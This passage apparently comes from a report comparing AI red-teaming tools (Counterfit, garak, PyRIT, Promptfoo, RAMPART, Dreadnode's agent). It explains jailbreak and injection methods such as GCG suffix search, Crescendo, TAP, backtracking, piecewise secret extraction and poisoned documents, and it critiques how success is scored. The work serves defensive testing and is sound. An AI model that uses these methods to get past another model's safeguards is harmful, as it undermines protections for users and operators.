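These answers suggest that a program that was easier to use would have solved only part of the problem. Using Counterfit required both a security tester who was allowed to examine the model and a data scientist who could explain its inputs, and at many of these companies the two had never met.

### What became of Counterfit

The latest version on the project's page is 1.1.0. As of March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, the repository had last changed on 4 October 2023, seven months after the announcement with MITRE, and 24 reported issues were still open. The page has no notice that Microsoft has retired the tool, and it still describes support for running it directly on Windows and macOS as work in progress. Its instructions use Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2024. A team that wants to use Counterfit today will probably need to repair it first.

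People still come across Counterfit. Ecosyste.ms counted 842 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again, and the OECD's *Counterfit*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists 942. But starring a project takes one click and doesn't show that the user installed it.

In a 2026 paper from Dreadnode, a former leader of the project wrote that Counterfit had been too complex for non-specialists. Dreadnode now sells a rival product, so he has a commercial reason to describe the older tool as difficult. However, users did have to write code for every new target, which supports his judgement. Complexity still cannot be the whole explanation, because the participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had never heard of such tools.

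Microsoft's red team now also had to attack generative AI, whose free-text answers do not fit a program built around fixed labels, and it developed PyRIT for that work.

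## How garak scans a language model

Unlike Counterfit, garak tests systems that return free text. The user starts it from a terminal and names a target. By default, it then tries every attack its developers have left enabled.

### One scan, step by step

A mild group of attacks shows how garak's parts work together. Language models that write code sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist, which *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) calls package hallucination. An attacker can ask a model coding questions, note the names it invents, and publish malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who follows the same advice will install that code. Willison recounts in *1st April 2024* (2024) how the researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea. Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models, registered a harmless package under an invented name that had come up repeatedly,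 and counted 30,000 downloads in three months.

garak tests for this weakness in seven programming languages. A scan for Python runs as follows:

1. The *generator* connects garak to the target. It can load a model on the tester's own computer, call a commercial service, or send requests to a company's own chatbot.
2. The *probe* supplies the prompts. This one asks for Python code for various tasks.
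3. A *buff*, if the tester has chosen one, changes each prompt before garak sends it, for example by paraphrasing it or putting it in lower case.
4. The generator sends each prompt several times and collects the replies.
5. The *detector* gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. Here it looks up every package that the code imports in Python's standard library and in a list of packages from PyPI, the main public repository for Python. If a name is on neither list, the reply scores 1.
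6. The *evaluator* counts each score that reaches a threshold as a *hit*, meaning a successful attack, and the rest as passes.

Another component, the *harness*, goes through the probes one by one and matches each with its detectors. Suppose the target is asked for a script to read weather-station files and writes one that imports "numpy" and "stationreader". "numpy" is a well-known library, but if "stationreader" is on neither list, garak records a hit.

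The main report file holds the prompt, the probe's settings, the replies and the detector's scores. garak updates it during the scan, so a tester can look at early results. A separate hit log contains only the successful attacks, and a web page summarises the run. The screen shows one line per detector with the number of passes and the total.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, contains many such results. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed on 236 of 240 replies to the Python probe (98.3%). The other four replies would matter more to an attacker, who needs only one invented name that the model keeps recommending.

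A tester should look up each name before reporting it. According to garak's documentation, the default PyPI list dates from 31 October 2024. It omits packages first published in 2025, so garak records a hit when a model correctly recommends one. Garak can also pass a reply containing a name the model invented, if somebody registers that name before garak's developers compile their list, even if the new package is malicious.

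### The default settings

Connecting garak to an application takes less work than connecting Counterfit did, because text goes in and text comes out. For a chatbot with its own web address, the tester writes a short settings file that gives the address, the access key, the format of a request and the field that contains the reply. garak's configuration guide lists these defaults for the scan itself:

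| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Replies per prompt | 5 |
| Prompts per probe | Up to about 256, for probes that can adjust the number |
| Buffs | None |
| Detectors | Only the main one for each probe |
| Score that counts as a hit | 0.5 |
| System prompt | A placeholder sentence |
| Score for a group of probes | The lowest in the group |

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's page as of December 2026, confirms that garak collects five replies to each prompt. A probe with 256 prompts therefore collects 1,280 replies, which takes about 43 minutes if they arrive one after another at two seconds each. Garak has more than 190 probes, but not all of them run by default. The developers chose the defaults partly for speed, and garak displays a warning that a default run may not be very thorough.

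The placeholder matters most to a company that tests its own application. A *system prompt* contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, such as "discuss only this bank's products". If a tester connects garak directly to the model and keeps the placeholder, the scan measures how the model behaves without those instructions. Connecting garak to the finished chatbot avoids this.

### Replaying the GCG suffixes

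Most of the probes in the original design are *static*, which means that they send prepared prompts whatever the target replies. A well-known example uses the results of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a string of apparent gibberish, the *suffix*, to the end of a forbidden request. It looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with agreement, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. For a request r, a suffix s and a desired opening t, the attack tries to minimise

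L(s) = −log P(t | r + s),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the opening. The search works on *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads:

1. Start with an arbitrary suffix.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position in the suffix, how much every possible replacement token would lower L. Keep the 256 most promising ones for each position.
3. Make 128 copies of the suffix and replace one token in each, choosing at random from those candidates.
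4. Compute the true L for every copy, keep the best one, and return to step 2.

The numbers are the defaults in garak's version, which runs for up to 500 rounds. Step 4 is necessary because a gradient predicts the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. HotFlip, the TextAttack recipe that ranks word swaps by gradient, applies the same idea to classifiers.

A full search can test 500 × 128 = 64,000 suffixes for a single request, and it needs white-box access. garak therefore leaves the search off by default and runs a second probe that reuses suffixes from earlier searches. This probe attaches each of 13 stored suffixes to two requests, one of which asks for a plan to steal from a charity. A tester can send the resulting 26 prompts to any model in a minute or two without computing a gradient.

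A stored suffix comes from a search on particular models and may not work on a model with different parameters. Derczynski and colleagues described GCG strings in 2024 as highly transferable, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that suffixes vary in effectiveness and that only some generalise well to new requests. Developers can also train a model to refuse the published strings, or block them with a filter, since few customers type anything similar. In March 2026, AVID recorded a scan of LFM2-24B-A2B, a model from Liquid AI, in which all 26 replies passed. These old strings failed on this model, but a new search on it might still succeed.

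Some stored attacks stay effective longer than others. According to AVID, the same model passed in only 2 of 9 replies to stored prompts from TAP, another automated attack. TAP's prompts use ordinary language, which is harder to filter out than gibberish. The detector in both scans looks for signs of refusal, so some of the seven replies that failed may be harmless despite containing no refusal.

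Derczynski and colleagues themselves argue that any fixed collection of prompts becomes less representative of real attacks as developers fix the problems it exposes. A static probe is still useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned, but it gives little information about new attacks.

### Probes that adapt

An *adaptive* probe uses the target's replies to write its next prompt. The 2024 paper describes one called atkgen, which uses a second language model as the attacker. Derczynski and colleagues selected exchanges in which people had provoked an AI system into toxic replies, then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue such conversations from the attacker's side. During a scan, a detector scores the target's replies for toxicity.

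atkgen drew toxic text from all seven models for which the paper gives results. The rate was 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, 17.0% for GPT-2, 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5. With about 100 replies per model, the last two rates differ by only about two replies, so they don't show which of those models was safer. The researchers could not finish the test on Cohere's models because the company's service rejected many of atkgen's messages as too toxic.

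How well an adaptive attack works depends on the model that writes it. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged that other developers had used atkgen's training conversations to make their own models behave better, so new targets had probably already learned from them. To keep atkgen current, garak can save successful attacks from its scans and use them for retraining. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA still called atkgen a prototype. In a more recent scan in the AVID database, atkgen drew 25 replies from Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct model, none of them toxic.

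By December 2026, the developers had added more jailbreak probes, including some that escalate over several messages. Probe names can be misleading. The "adaptive_attacks" probe is named after a 2024 paper whose method includes searching for a suitable suffix, but garak's documentation describes the probe as "template-only", so it belongs with the static probes.

### How garak scores the replies

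The basic result for a probe is the attack success rate over all replies, or its complement, the pass rate. Neither rate shows how the successes are distributed across prompts. Suppose a probe sends five prompts to each of two models and collects five replies per prompt. On the first model, every prompt succeeds once. On the second, one prompt succeeds all five times and the other four never do. Both models have a success rate of 5/25 = 20%.

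garak therefore also calculates *hit@k*, the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a hit, averaged over the prompts. For a prompt with n replies, of which c are hits,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@3 is 60% and hit@5 is 100%. garak's *Reporting*, the guide to its output, justifies the measure by pointing out that an attacker can keep retrying and needs only one success.

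In the example, hit@5 is 100% for the first model and 20% for the second. The lower score doesn't make the second model safer, because anyone who learns the one effective prompt can break it on the first try. A tester has to read the results for individual prompts to see this.

#### Comparison with other models

A pass rate of 70% might be good or bad, depending on how hard the probe is. garak compares it with results from a set of reference models by computing

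Z = (p − μ) / σ,

where p is the target's pass rate, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference models' pass rates. If the reference models average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target with 70% has a Z-score of +1. garak's *Calibration* calls scores between −0.125 and +0.125 "competitive", which covers the middle 10% of models if the scores follow a normal distribution.

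The Z-score compares a target with the reference models, so a target can score well and still fail 30% of the time, or score low despite passing 97% of the time if nearly all the reference models pass 99%. The developers look for recent reference models in three size classes, with at most two from any provider, and prefer models with downloadable parameters because these are easiest to test. A good Z-score therefore doesn't show that a target matches the best commercial models, which companies mostly keep closed.

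garak converts the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A group of probes gets the lowest grade of any member, so nine excellent results can't hide one terrible one. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes a further step that combines the grades into a single score and gives failures on important probes more weight.

### What a clean scan can rule out

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. The chance of seeing no hits in n tries is

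(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 3% chance of a hit, the chance of seeing no hits in 100 independent tries is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3%. For n tries with no hits, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

A rate well below that limit can still be useful to an attacker. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no hits in 100 independent tries, so the tester could easily miss it. An attacker who makes another 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. The table gives the limits for scans of different lengths.

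| Independent tries without a hit | Highest rate still plausible (95%) | Attacker's chance of a hit in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The first row has as many tries as the GCG scan of LFM2-24B-A2B. The third has as many as a scan of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which passed on all 240 replies to the package probe for Rust, according to AVID. Even if a model passes all 240 independent tries, an attack could still work about once in 80 attempts.

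For a probe with at least 30 results, garak prints a 95% confidence interval beside the success rate. It calculates the interval with the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of random samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies between them. The basic method can't measure the uncertainty of a clean scan, because every sample drawn from 100 passes also consists of 100 passes. In that case, a tester should use the formula above.

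#### Why five replies are not five independent tries

Replies to the same prompt come from the same model and system prompt, so they differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If the model recognises a prompt as one to refuse, all five replies will probably be refusals. If the tester has turned the randomness off, the replies may be identical. Extra replies help to catch a prompt that works occasionally, but they add little information about other prompts.

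A standard correction from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent tries:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of replies, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. Consider 100 replies without a hit, five for each of 20 prompts. If ρ is 0, they count as 100 tries, and the limit is 3%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 33, and the limit rises to almost 9%. If replies to the same prompt always agree, there are really only 20 tries, and the limit is about 14%.

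Different prompts can also be related. The 26 GCG prompts contain only two requests, so a model that firmly refuses both will pass every time. For the same number of replies, a tester usually learns more from 100 different prompts than from 20 prompts sent five times each.

The attacker's 63% chance of success also assumes that attempts are independent. An average rate of 1% might mean that each of 100 prompts works 1% of the time, or that one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends all 100 prompts once is certain to succeed, but repeating any of the other 99 prompts would never work.

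### The makers' case for exploring

Derczynski and colleagues did not design garak to certify that a model is safe, so these limits would not surprise them. They define an attack by what the application's builder intended, and so conclude that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". For example, a model that writes insults has failed if it is a bank's assistant, but it may be working as intended if it generates test data for a toxicity filter.

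The garak paper also points out that a benchmark can test only for weaknesses its designers already have in mind. The list of possible weaknesses has no end, and a red team is useful because it brings an outside view. For this reason, the paper calls it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark. It describes a grid with attack methods along one side and possible harms along the other, and garak is meant to show where on the grid a model is likely to fail. People then use the results to write or revise the policy.

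This is a good argument against using a pass rate as a safety certificate, but dismissing benchmarks as unproductive goes too far. The company can still measure progress by repeating scans, as Microsoft advised with Counterfit, provided it uses the same version of garak and the same settings each time. The developers have since moved towards benchmarking by adding Z-scores, grades and an overall score. These features make a scan easier to read, but they also encourage people to rank models, which the paper warned against.

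### How far the comparison with Nmap holds

Garak's developers modelled it on Nmap, a network scanner. Both programs let a tester examine a system from outside, without its source code, and both come with a large stock of tests, so the tester doesn't have to write them.

Garak's results are harder to interpret than Nmap's. A computer has about 65,000 numbered ports for each of the main internet protocols, and Nmap can try them all. Published standards define how a machine should respond, so an open port usually responds the same way each time. No scanner can try every prompt, and a language model may refuse a request four times and comply the fifth. Deciding whether it complied also takes judgement, and garak's detectors make mistakes. The package probe is most like Nmap because it can check a name against a list.

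Nmap can discover machines that a company has forgotten about, whereas garak's user must already know the target and how to connect to it. Garak's purpose is closer to that of a vulnerability scanner that tries known attacks on a named system. In December 2024, NVIDIA called garak "nmap for LLMs" on its page, but two years later it said only that garak does "somewhat similar things" to Nmap and Metasploit.

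### Changes up to autumn 2026

In 2024, garak's probes were only in English and covered about 20 families of attack. The developers have since added ways to translate prompts into other languages, and SourceForge (2025) lists new audio probes in version 0.12.0, from July 2025. Version 0.14.0 followed in February 2026 with redesigned web reports, according to the product directory AppSec Santa. The December 2026 page, for version 0.18.0, also lists probes for images and for *agents* (models that can use tools). It describes garak as suitable for anything from a bare model to a complete application.

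By default, garak now collects five replies per prompt, down from ten at the end of 2024. For a prompt that works 10% of the time, this lowers the chance of seeing at least one hit from 65% to 41%, assuming the replies are independent. The change halves the cost of a scan, and a tester can reverse it with one setting.

The most important change in 2026 separates the method of an attack from its purpose, which garak calls the *intent*. The older encoding probes show why this was needed. They send text in an encoding such as Base64, which represents ordinary text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and garak's detector counts a hit if the decoded text appears in the reply. But decoding Base64 is normal for a capable model. NVIDIA's page shows an early version of ChatGPT doing much worse on these probes than an older, weaker model, perhaps only because ChatGPT was better at decoding.

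The new versions hide an instruction in the encoded text and test whether the model acts on it. They don't run by default, but by October 2026 a tester could select them by intent with a new option described in garak's command reference. The report then gives the pass rate for each combination of attack method and intent in a table, much like the grid in the 2024 paper. A bank can look up the harms its policy forbids and see which methods, if any, produced them.

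## How PyRIT and Promptfoo run attacks that adapt

Most of garak's probes don't adapt to the model's replies, but a person seeking a forbidden answer would read the refusal and reword the request. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for red teams, automates this exchange by having a second language model write each message, as garak's atkgen probe does. Promptfoo can run similar attacks as part of the tests developers run on their own applications.

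### PyRIT's components

PyRIT has six main components:

- The *target* receives the prompts. It is usually a language model or an application built on one, and PyRIT can reach it through a web request or an automated browser. A storage account can also be a target. To test for indirect prompt injection, a tester can have PyRIT put a poisoned document there and then ask an assistant to read it.
- A *dataset* supplies starting material, such as prompts and jailbreak templates.
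- A *converter* changes a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it, saving it as a Word document or writing it across an image. Testers can combine several converters.
- A *scorer* does the same job as garak's detector. Many scorers use a *judge model*, a language model that reads the reply and decides whether it meets the tester's condition.
- The *memory* stores messages and scores in a database.
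- The *attack* connects the other five and decides what to send next.

Microsoft likens the components to Lego bricks because a tester can replace one without rewriting the others. For example, a team can run the same attack on two chatbots by changing only the target. The memory stores harmful text and any private data that the target leaks. *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the toolkit by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends keeping stored conversations in an isolated environment.

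Microsoft has renamed some parts of PyRIT since 2024, when it called the attack component an *orchestrator*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* still uses that name. Microsoft released version 1.0 on 24 July 2026. According to Rubinlake, it renamed attack strategies to *techniques*, shortened "PromptConverter" to "Converter", changed how the memory stores conversations and dropped support for older code. Teams with scripts from 2024 or 2025 have to update them.

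According to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1, the toolkit comes as a Python framework, a graphical interface and a command-line scanner. The scanner runs *scenarios*, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes as reusable packages of attacks, datasets and scoring. PyRIT 1.0 added some of garak's attacks, so the two toolkits now overlap more than they did in 2024.

### The basic loop

PyRIT's simplest adaptive attack works as follows:

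1. The tester writes an objective, such as "make the assistant reveal its system prompt", and sets a limit on the number of turns. A turn is one message and its reply, and the default limit is ten.
2. The *attacker model* reads the objective and writes a message.
3. PyRIT applies any converters and sends the message to the target.
4. The scorer decides whether the reply meets the objective.
5. If it does, the attack stops. Otherwise, the attacker model reads the reply and the scorer's feedback, and the loop returns to step 2.

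In symbols, the next message is

m_{t+1} = A(g, h_t),

where A is the attacker model, g is the objective, and h_t is the record of all messages, replies and scores so far. In a static probe, the next message doesn't depend on h_t.

Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* contains a sample run from June 2026 with a limit of two turns. The objective was to get instructions for a petrol bomb. The attacker model's first message was a request for a "fiery drink", and the target replied with a recipe for a chilli margarita. The second message was a request for the weapon by name. The target refused, and the attack failed after about 16 seconds. The second message responded to the first reply, but it was so blunt that a refusal was likely. A better attacker model might have used the turn to move closer to the subject.

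Many commercial models refuse to write attacks. Microsoft therefore recommends an attacker model without content moderation, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* mentions using uncensored versions of models such as GPT-4. Most outside teams probably cannot rent an uncensored commercial model. They can use an uncensored open-weight model instead, but their results may differ from Microsoft's even with the same code and target.

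PyRIT also includes attacks that need no attacker model. In one, PyRIT requests a secret in pieces, such as characters 1 to 50 and then 51 to 100, and joins the replies. Testers found in hacking contests that some models would reveal parts of a secret that they refused to give in full.

### Crescendo

*Crescendo* starts with a harmless question and moves towards the objective in small steps, each building on the target's last reply. Microsoft attributes its success to language models' tendency to give extra weight to recent text, continue patterns and rely on text they wrote. A model that has already discussed a subject for several turns may therefore answer a question it would have refused at the start.

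In Microsoft's sample run, the objective was to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. The attacker model first sent a question about the history of lockpicking, then one about how modern tools use the old methods. Neither question was a request for instructions. The judge model gave the second reply the highest score, and the attack succeeded after 55 seconds.

If the target refuses, PyRIT *backtracks*. It removes the refused message and the refusal from the conversation, and the attacker model tries a different approach. A refusal left in the conversation could make the target more likely to refuse again.

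Backtracking works only if the tester can edit the conversation history. This is easy with a service that receives the whole conversation with every request, because PyRIT can leave out the refused part. Many chat websites keep the history on their own servers, so unless the site lets users edit earlier messages, an attacker has to start again and hope that the target gives similar replies. Testing the underlying model with Crescendo may therefore overstate how easily a customer could attack the finished website.

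Each completed turn can take four model calls: one to write the message, one to answer it, one to check for a refusal and one to score the reply. A refused attempt takes three, because PyRIT doesn't need to score it against the objective. With the default limits of ten turns and ten backtracks, the maximum is

10 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 70 calls.

The target receives at most 20 of these. The sample run took two turns without a refusal, so it needed about eight calls.

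### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Crescendo follows one conversation at a time. *Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP) tries several approaches at once and drops the weakest. With PyRIT's default settings, it works like this:

1. The attacker model writes three different prompts for the same objective.
2. A judge model checks whether each prompt is still about the objective, and PyRIT discards any that have drifted off the subject.
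3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and a scorer rates each reply.
4. If a score reaches the threshold, the attack stops. Otherwise, PyRIT keeps the three best branches.
5. The attacker model writes two new prompts for each surviving branch, using the earlier replies and scores, and the process repeats from step 2. The limit is five rounds.

Suppose one of the six prompts in the second round is off topic and the replies to the other five score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, as in Microsoft's sample run, none succeeds. PyRIT keeps the branches that scored 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the attacker model writes two new prompts for each.

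If the width is w, the depth is d and the branching factor is b, the attack writes at most

w + (d − 1) · w · b

prompts. The defaults give 3 + 4 × 3 × 2 = 27. Each prompt needs up to four calls, for writing, checking, answering and scoring, so the maximum is 108 calls for one objective. Doubling the width doubles the cost, to 216 calls.

PyRIT treats an older attack, PAIR, as a version of TAP in which the branches never split and prompts aren't checked for staying on topic. The table compares the maximum number of model calls at the default settings, assuming that language models do all the scoring and no call has to be repeated.

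| Attack | Limits | Messages to the target | Model calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 10 turns | 10 | 30 |
| PAIR | 3 branches, 5 rounds | 15 | 45 |
| Crescendo | 10 turns, 10 backtracks | 20 | 70 |
| TAP | 3 branches kept, 5 rounds | 27 | 108 |

TAP could need 10,800 calls for 100 objectives. A tester could instead use that many calls to send thousands of prepared prompts with garak, which would cover many more kinds of weakness but examine each less closely. Adaptive attacks make more sense for a short list of serious risks.

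An attack's success rate also depends on how many messages it sends. A fixed prompt that works 5% of the time has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in 27 independent tries, so a TAP success rate of 75% with the same number of messages would be no better than repetition. To find out whether adapting helps, a tester has to give the fixed prompt as many tries as TAP gets messages.

Adaptive attacks also depend more on the scorer than static attacks do, because the scorer determines which branches survive and when the attack stops. In Microsoft's sample TAP run, the judge model gave a passing score of 0.85 to a reply about being locked out of a house, while noting that the reply didn't explain how to pick a lock. The attack stopped there and reported a success.

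### Hours instead of weeks

When Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, it said the toolkit had sped up its red team's test of one of its Copilot assistants. The team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in "hours instead of weeks".

The "weeks" appear to be an estimate, because Microsoft did not report doing the same work by hand. A saving of this size is still plausible. If a person needs two minutes to write a prompt, send it and judge the reply, 3,000 prompts take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

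The claim is about how quickly the team could produce and score prompts. Microsoft did not report how many weaknesses the exercise found, how often the scorer was right, or what its testers would have found by hand in the same time. A person wouldn't normally write 3,000 prompts about one kind of harm. After 50 refusals, a good tester would try something else and might find a weakness the same afternoon.

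The example is also weak evidence for adaptive attacks, because generating a large batch of prompts and scoring the replies doesn't require Crescendo or TAP. It does support automating repetitive work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's red team from fully manual probing to work supported by automation. According to the paper, running many tests also helps the team estimate how often a failure will occur, which a person can't do from a few attempts. The testers still choose the objectives, and they use PyRIT to find areas that deserve a closer look by hand.

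### Promptfoo's configuration file

A PyRIT user typically starts with a risk to investigate, while a Promptfoo user starts with an application to test and describes it in a configuration file. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) write in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that this design mainly emphasizes reproducible tests. They work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing product, but their description of the file matches how developers use it.

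The file contains the application's address, a description of its purpose, and two lists:

- *Plugins* generate the tests. Each plugin covers one kind of weakness, and a language model uses the description to write tests that suit the application. For a bank's chatbot, a plugin for access control might write messages in which one customer asks for another's balance. For a clinic's chatbot, the same plugin might ask for another patient's test results.
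- *Strategies* change how the application receives those tests. Simple ones encode or translate the text. Others, including a version of Crescendo, continue the conversation according to the replies.

Promptfoo then grades each reply for the weakness the plugin covers, so it can pass a reply that reveals the user's own account balance and fail one that reveals someone else's. A general scanner can't make this distinction unless the tester adds a rule for it.

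The number of tests grows quickly. If a developer selects eight plugins with five tests each and applies three strategies to all of them, there are 40 original tests and 120 altered ones, or 160 in total. If one strategy allows conversations of up to ten turns, its 40 tests alone may require 400 messages to the application.

Because the configuration is a text file, developers can store it with the application's code and run the tests before every software release. This can catch weaknesses that an occasional assessment would miss. For example, a developer may shorten the system prompt to save money and accidentally delete the sentence that forbids discussing other customers. If the team reuses the tests from the previous release, it can compare the two versions directly. Newly generated tests may find other weaknesses but make the comparison less reliable.

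Many teams automatically block a release when any test fails, which can cause too many false alarms with language models. If the grader has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a weakness in each of 160 tests, a safe release has only about a 20% chance of passing them all. Rubinlake advises against using PyRIT to block releases for a similar reason, and suggests running it nightly and having a security engineer review the results. The same arrangement would suit Promptfoo's adaptive strategies, while a few simple tests with clear answers could still block a release.

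### Microsoft's tool for developers

Microsoft has since released RAMPART, its own tool for testing during development, which is built on PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes RAMPART as a framework for engineers who are still writing an application, and PyRIT as better suited to security researchers who examine a finished system from outside. Engineers write RAMPART tests in pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and can turn a red team's finding into a test that runs whenever the code changes. RAMPART's most developed tests cover indirect prompt injection, and they can check which tools an agent used as well as what it wrote.

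RAMPART can repeat a test and require the application to behave safely in a given share of the runs, such as 80%, so that a single reply matters less. If an attack works 40% of the time, a single run misses it 60% of the time. A test that requires at least eight safe runs out of ten misses it only 17% of the time, if the runs are independent.

The same rule is too lenient for some attacks. If a malicious email makes an assistant forward its owner's inbox 20% of the time, the assistant still passes the ten-run test about two times in three. An attacker who sends ten such emails has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The team should set the limit based on how much harm one success could do.

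The table compares the four tools for testing language models.

| Tool | What the user provides | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| garak | A target and, if needed, a choice of probes | A quick first scan for many known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Objectives, a target, an attacker model and scorers | A red team examining a few serious risks in depth |
| Promptfoo | A description of the application, plugins and strategies | Developers who test each release of one application |
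| RAMPART | Tests written in Python | Engineers who want to keep a known weakness from returning |

A security team can also use Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, and a developer can also run PyRIT's ready-made scenarios. But PyRIT requires more knowledge of attacks, and Promptfoo works best for someone who knows exactly what the application should and shouldn't do. At a small company, the developer who built the application may be the only person who knows that.

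### Agents that choose the attacks

PyRIT can run several attacks in a fixed order, such as Crescendo followed by a single direct prompt, and stop at the first success. The tester still has to choose the attacks and their order. The next step is to have an AI agent make those decisions.

Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced the addition of PyRIT to Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. Despite the product's name, Rubinlake describes it as a service that applies PyRIT's attacks and reports a success rate, not as an agent that plans its own tests.

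Dreadnode's agent does more of the planning. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects from a catalogue of more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. Transforms are Dreadnode's equivalent of PyRIT's converters, and some come from PyRIT. The agent then writes a Python script, runs it, collects the results and rates their severity. The tester can reply with an instruction such as "try Crescendo" without describing the target again. Because the agent saves the script, the team can inspect it or run it without the agent.

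Dheekonda and colleagues designed the agent so that users don't have to do the programming that the older toolkits require. They know those toolkits well, since Dheekonda worked on PyRIT at Microsoft and Pearce helped launch Counterfit. Their catalogue also includes four attacks on conventional classifiers, including HopSkipJump, so a team can test an image classifier and a chatbot with the same software.

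#### The test on Llama Scout

Dheekonda and colleagues demonstrated the agent by attacking Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful content and bias. The agent chose Crescendo, TAP and a related attack called Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP). It tried the goals with four transforms and without any. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks consisting of 7,727 trials, without the tester writing any code.

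The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, which matches its count of 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But it classifies only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 (3.0%) as partial successes. The other 253 were refusals. If each finding comes from a different attack, at least 573 − 421 = 152 findings come from attacks that the paper classifies as refusals. Exactly 152 findings have the lowest severity rating, which suggests that the 85% includes replies with a low but not negligible score. The success rate would be about 60% if only full jailbreaks counted.

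Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP. No mixture of those figures can average 85%, so the rates for individual attacks must be calculated from a different total. The researchers may have counted a goal as achieved if any of several attempts worked. The number of trials is easier to interpret. TAP needed an average of 25.4 per goal, compared with 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for GAP, so trying several branches was an inefficient way to attack this model.

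Llama Scout was also too easy a target to test how well the agent chooses its methods. Attacks without any transform succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% for attacks that used Base64 encoding. When nearly every method works, a poor choice has little effect on the success rate. A stronger model, or an application with its own filters, would better test whether the agent can detect a failing approach and find a better one. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so mistakes in its judging could also have misdirected the attacks.

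Dheekonda and colleagues write that their agent reduces weeks of manual work to hours, but they did not time a person doing the same assessment with PyRIT, a gap that Microsoft's Copilot claim shares. They acknowledge that the test was short partly because it used few attacks and goals, and that a complete assessment would take days. They also did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's.

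Dheekonda and colleagues cite a larger 2025 study, co-written by Pearce and Landers, as evidence for automation. It covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who can automate an attack may also be better attackers, so automation may explain only part of the difference.

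## How scanners decide that an attack succeeded

A tester who attacks an image classifier only has to compare the labels from before and after the attack. A language model replies in free text, which has to be read to tell whether it gives the attacker what they wanted. A single scan can produce tens of thousands of replies, so scanners use detectors to check them, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*.

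A detector can miss a successful attack or report a failed one as a success. Its *detection rate* is the share of successful attacks it reports, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of failed attacks it reports as successes. Both rates affect the attack success rate in the scanner's report, so that figure depends on the detector as well as the target.

The detector also needs a definition of success. In garak, the judge-model detector "Refusal" records a hit whenever the target doesn't refuse, while another, "Jailbreak", does so only if the reply contains harmful content. If a model responds to a request for malware with "Sure, here it is" and a program that prints the date, "Refusal" should record a hit and "Jailbreak" a pass.

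Some test prompts make the definition of a successful attack even less clear. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Some were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The models in the earlier study complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack, partly because some requests gave them no reason to refuse.

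### String matching

The simplest detectors search for particular words. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how early versions of PyRIT checked whether a password appeared in the output, or took the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. The password check works unless the model disguises the password, for example by spelling it backwards. The refusal check is less reliable because a model can apologise and then comply.

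Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, give two examples of such errors:

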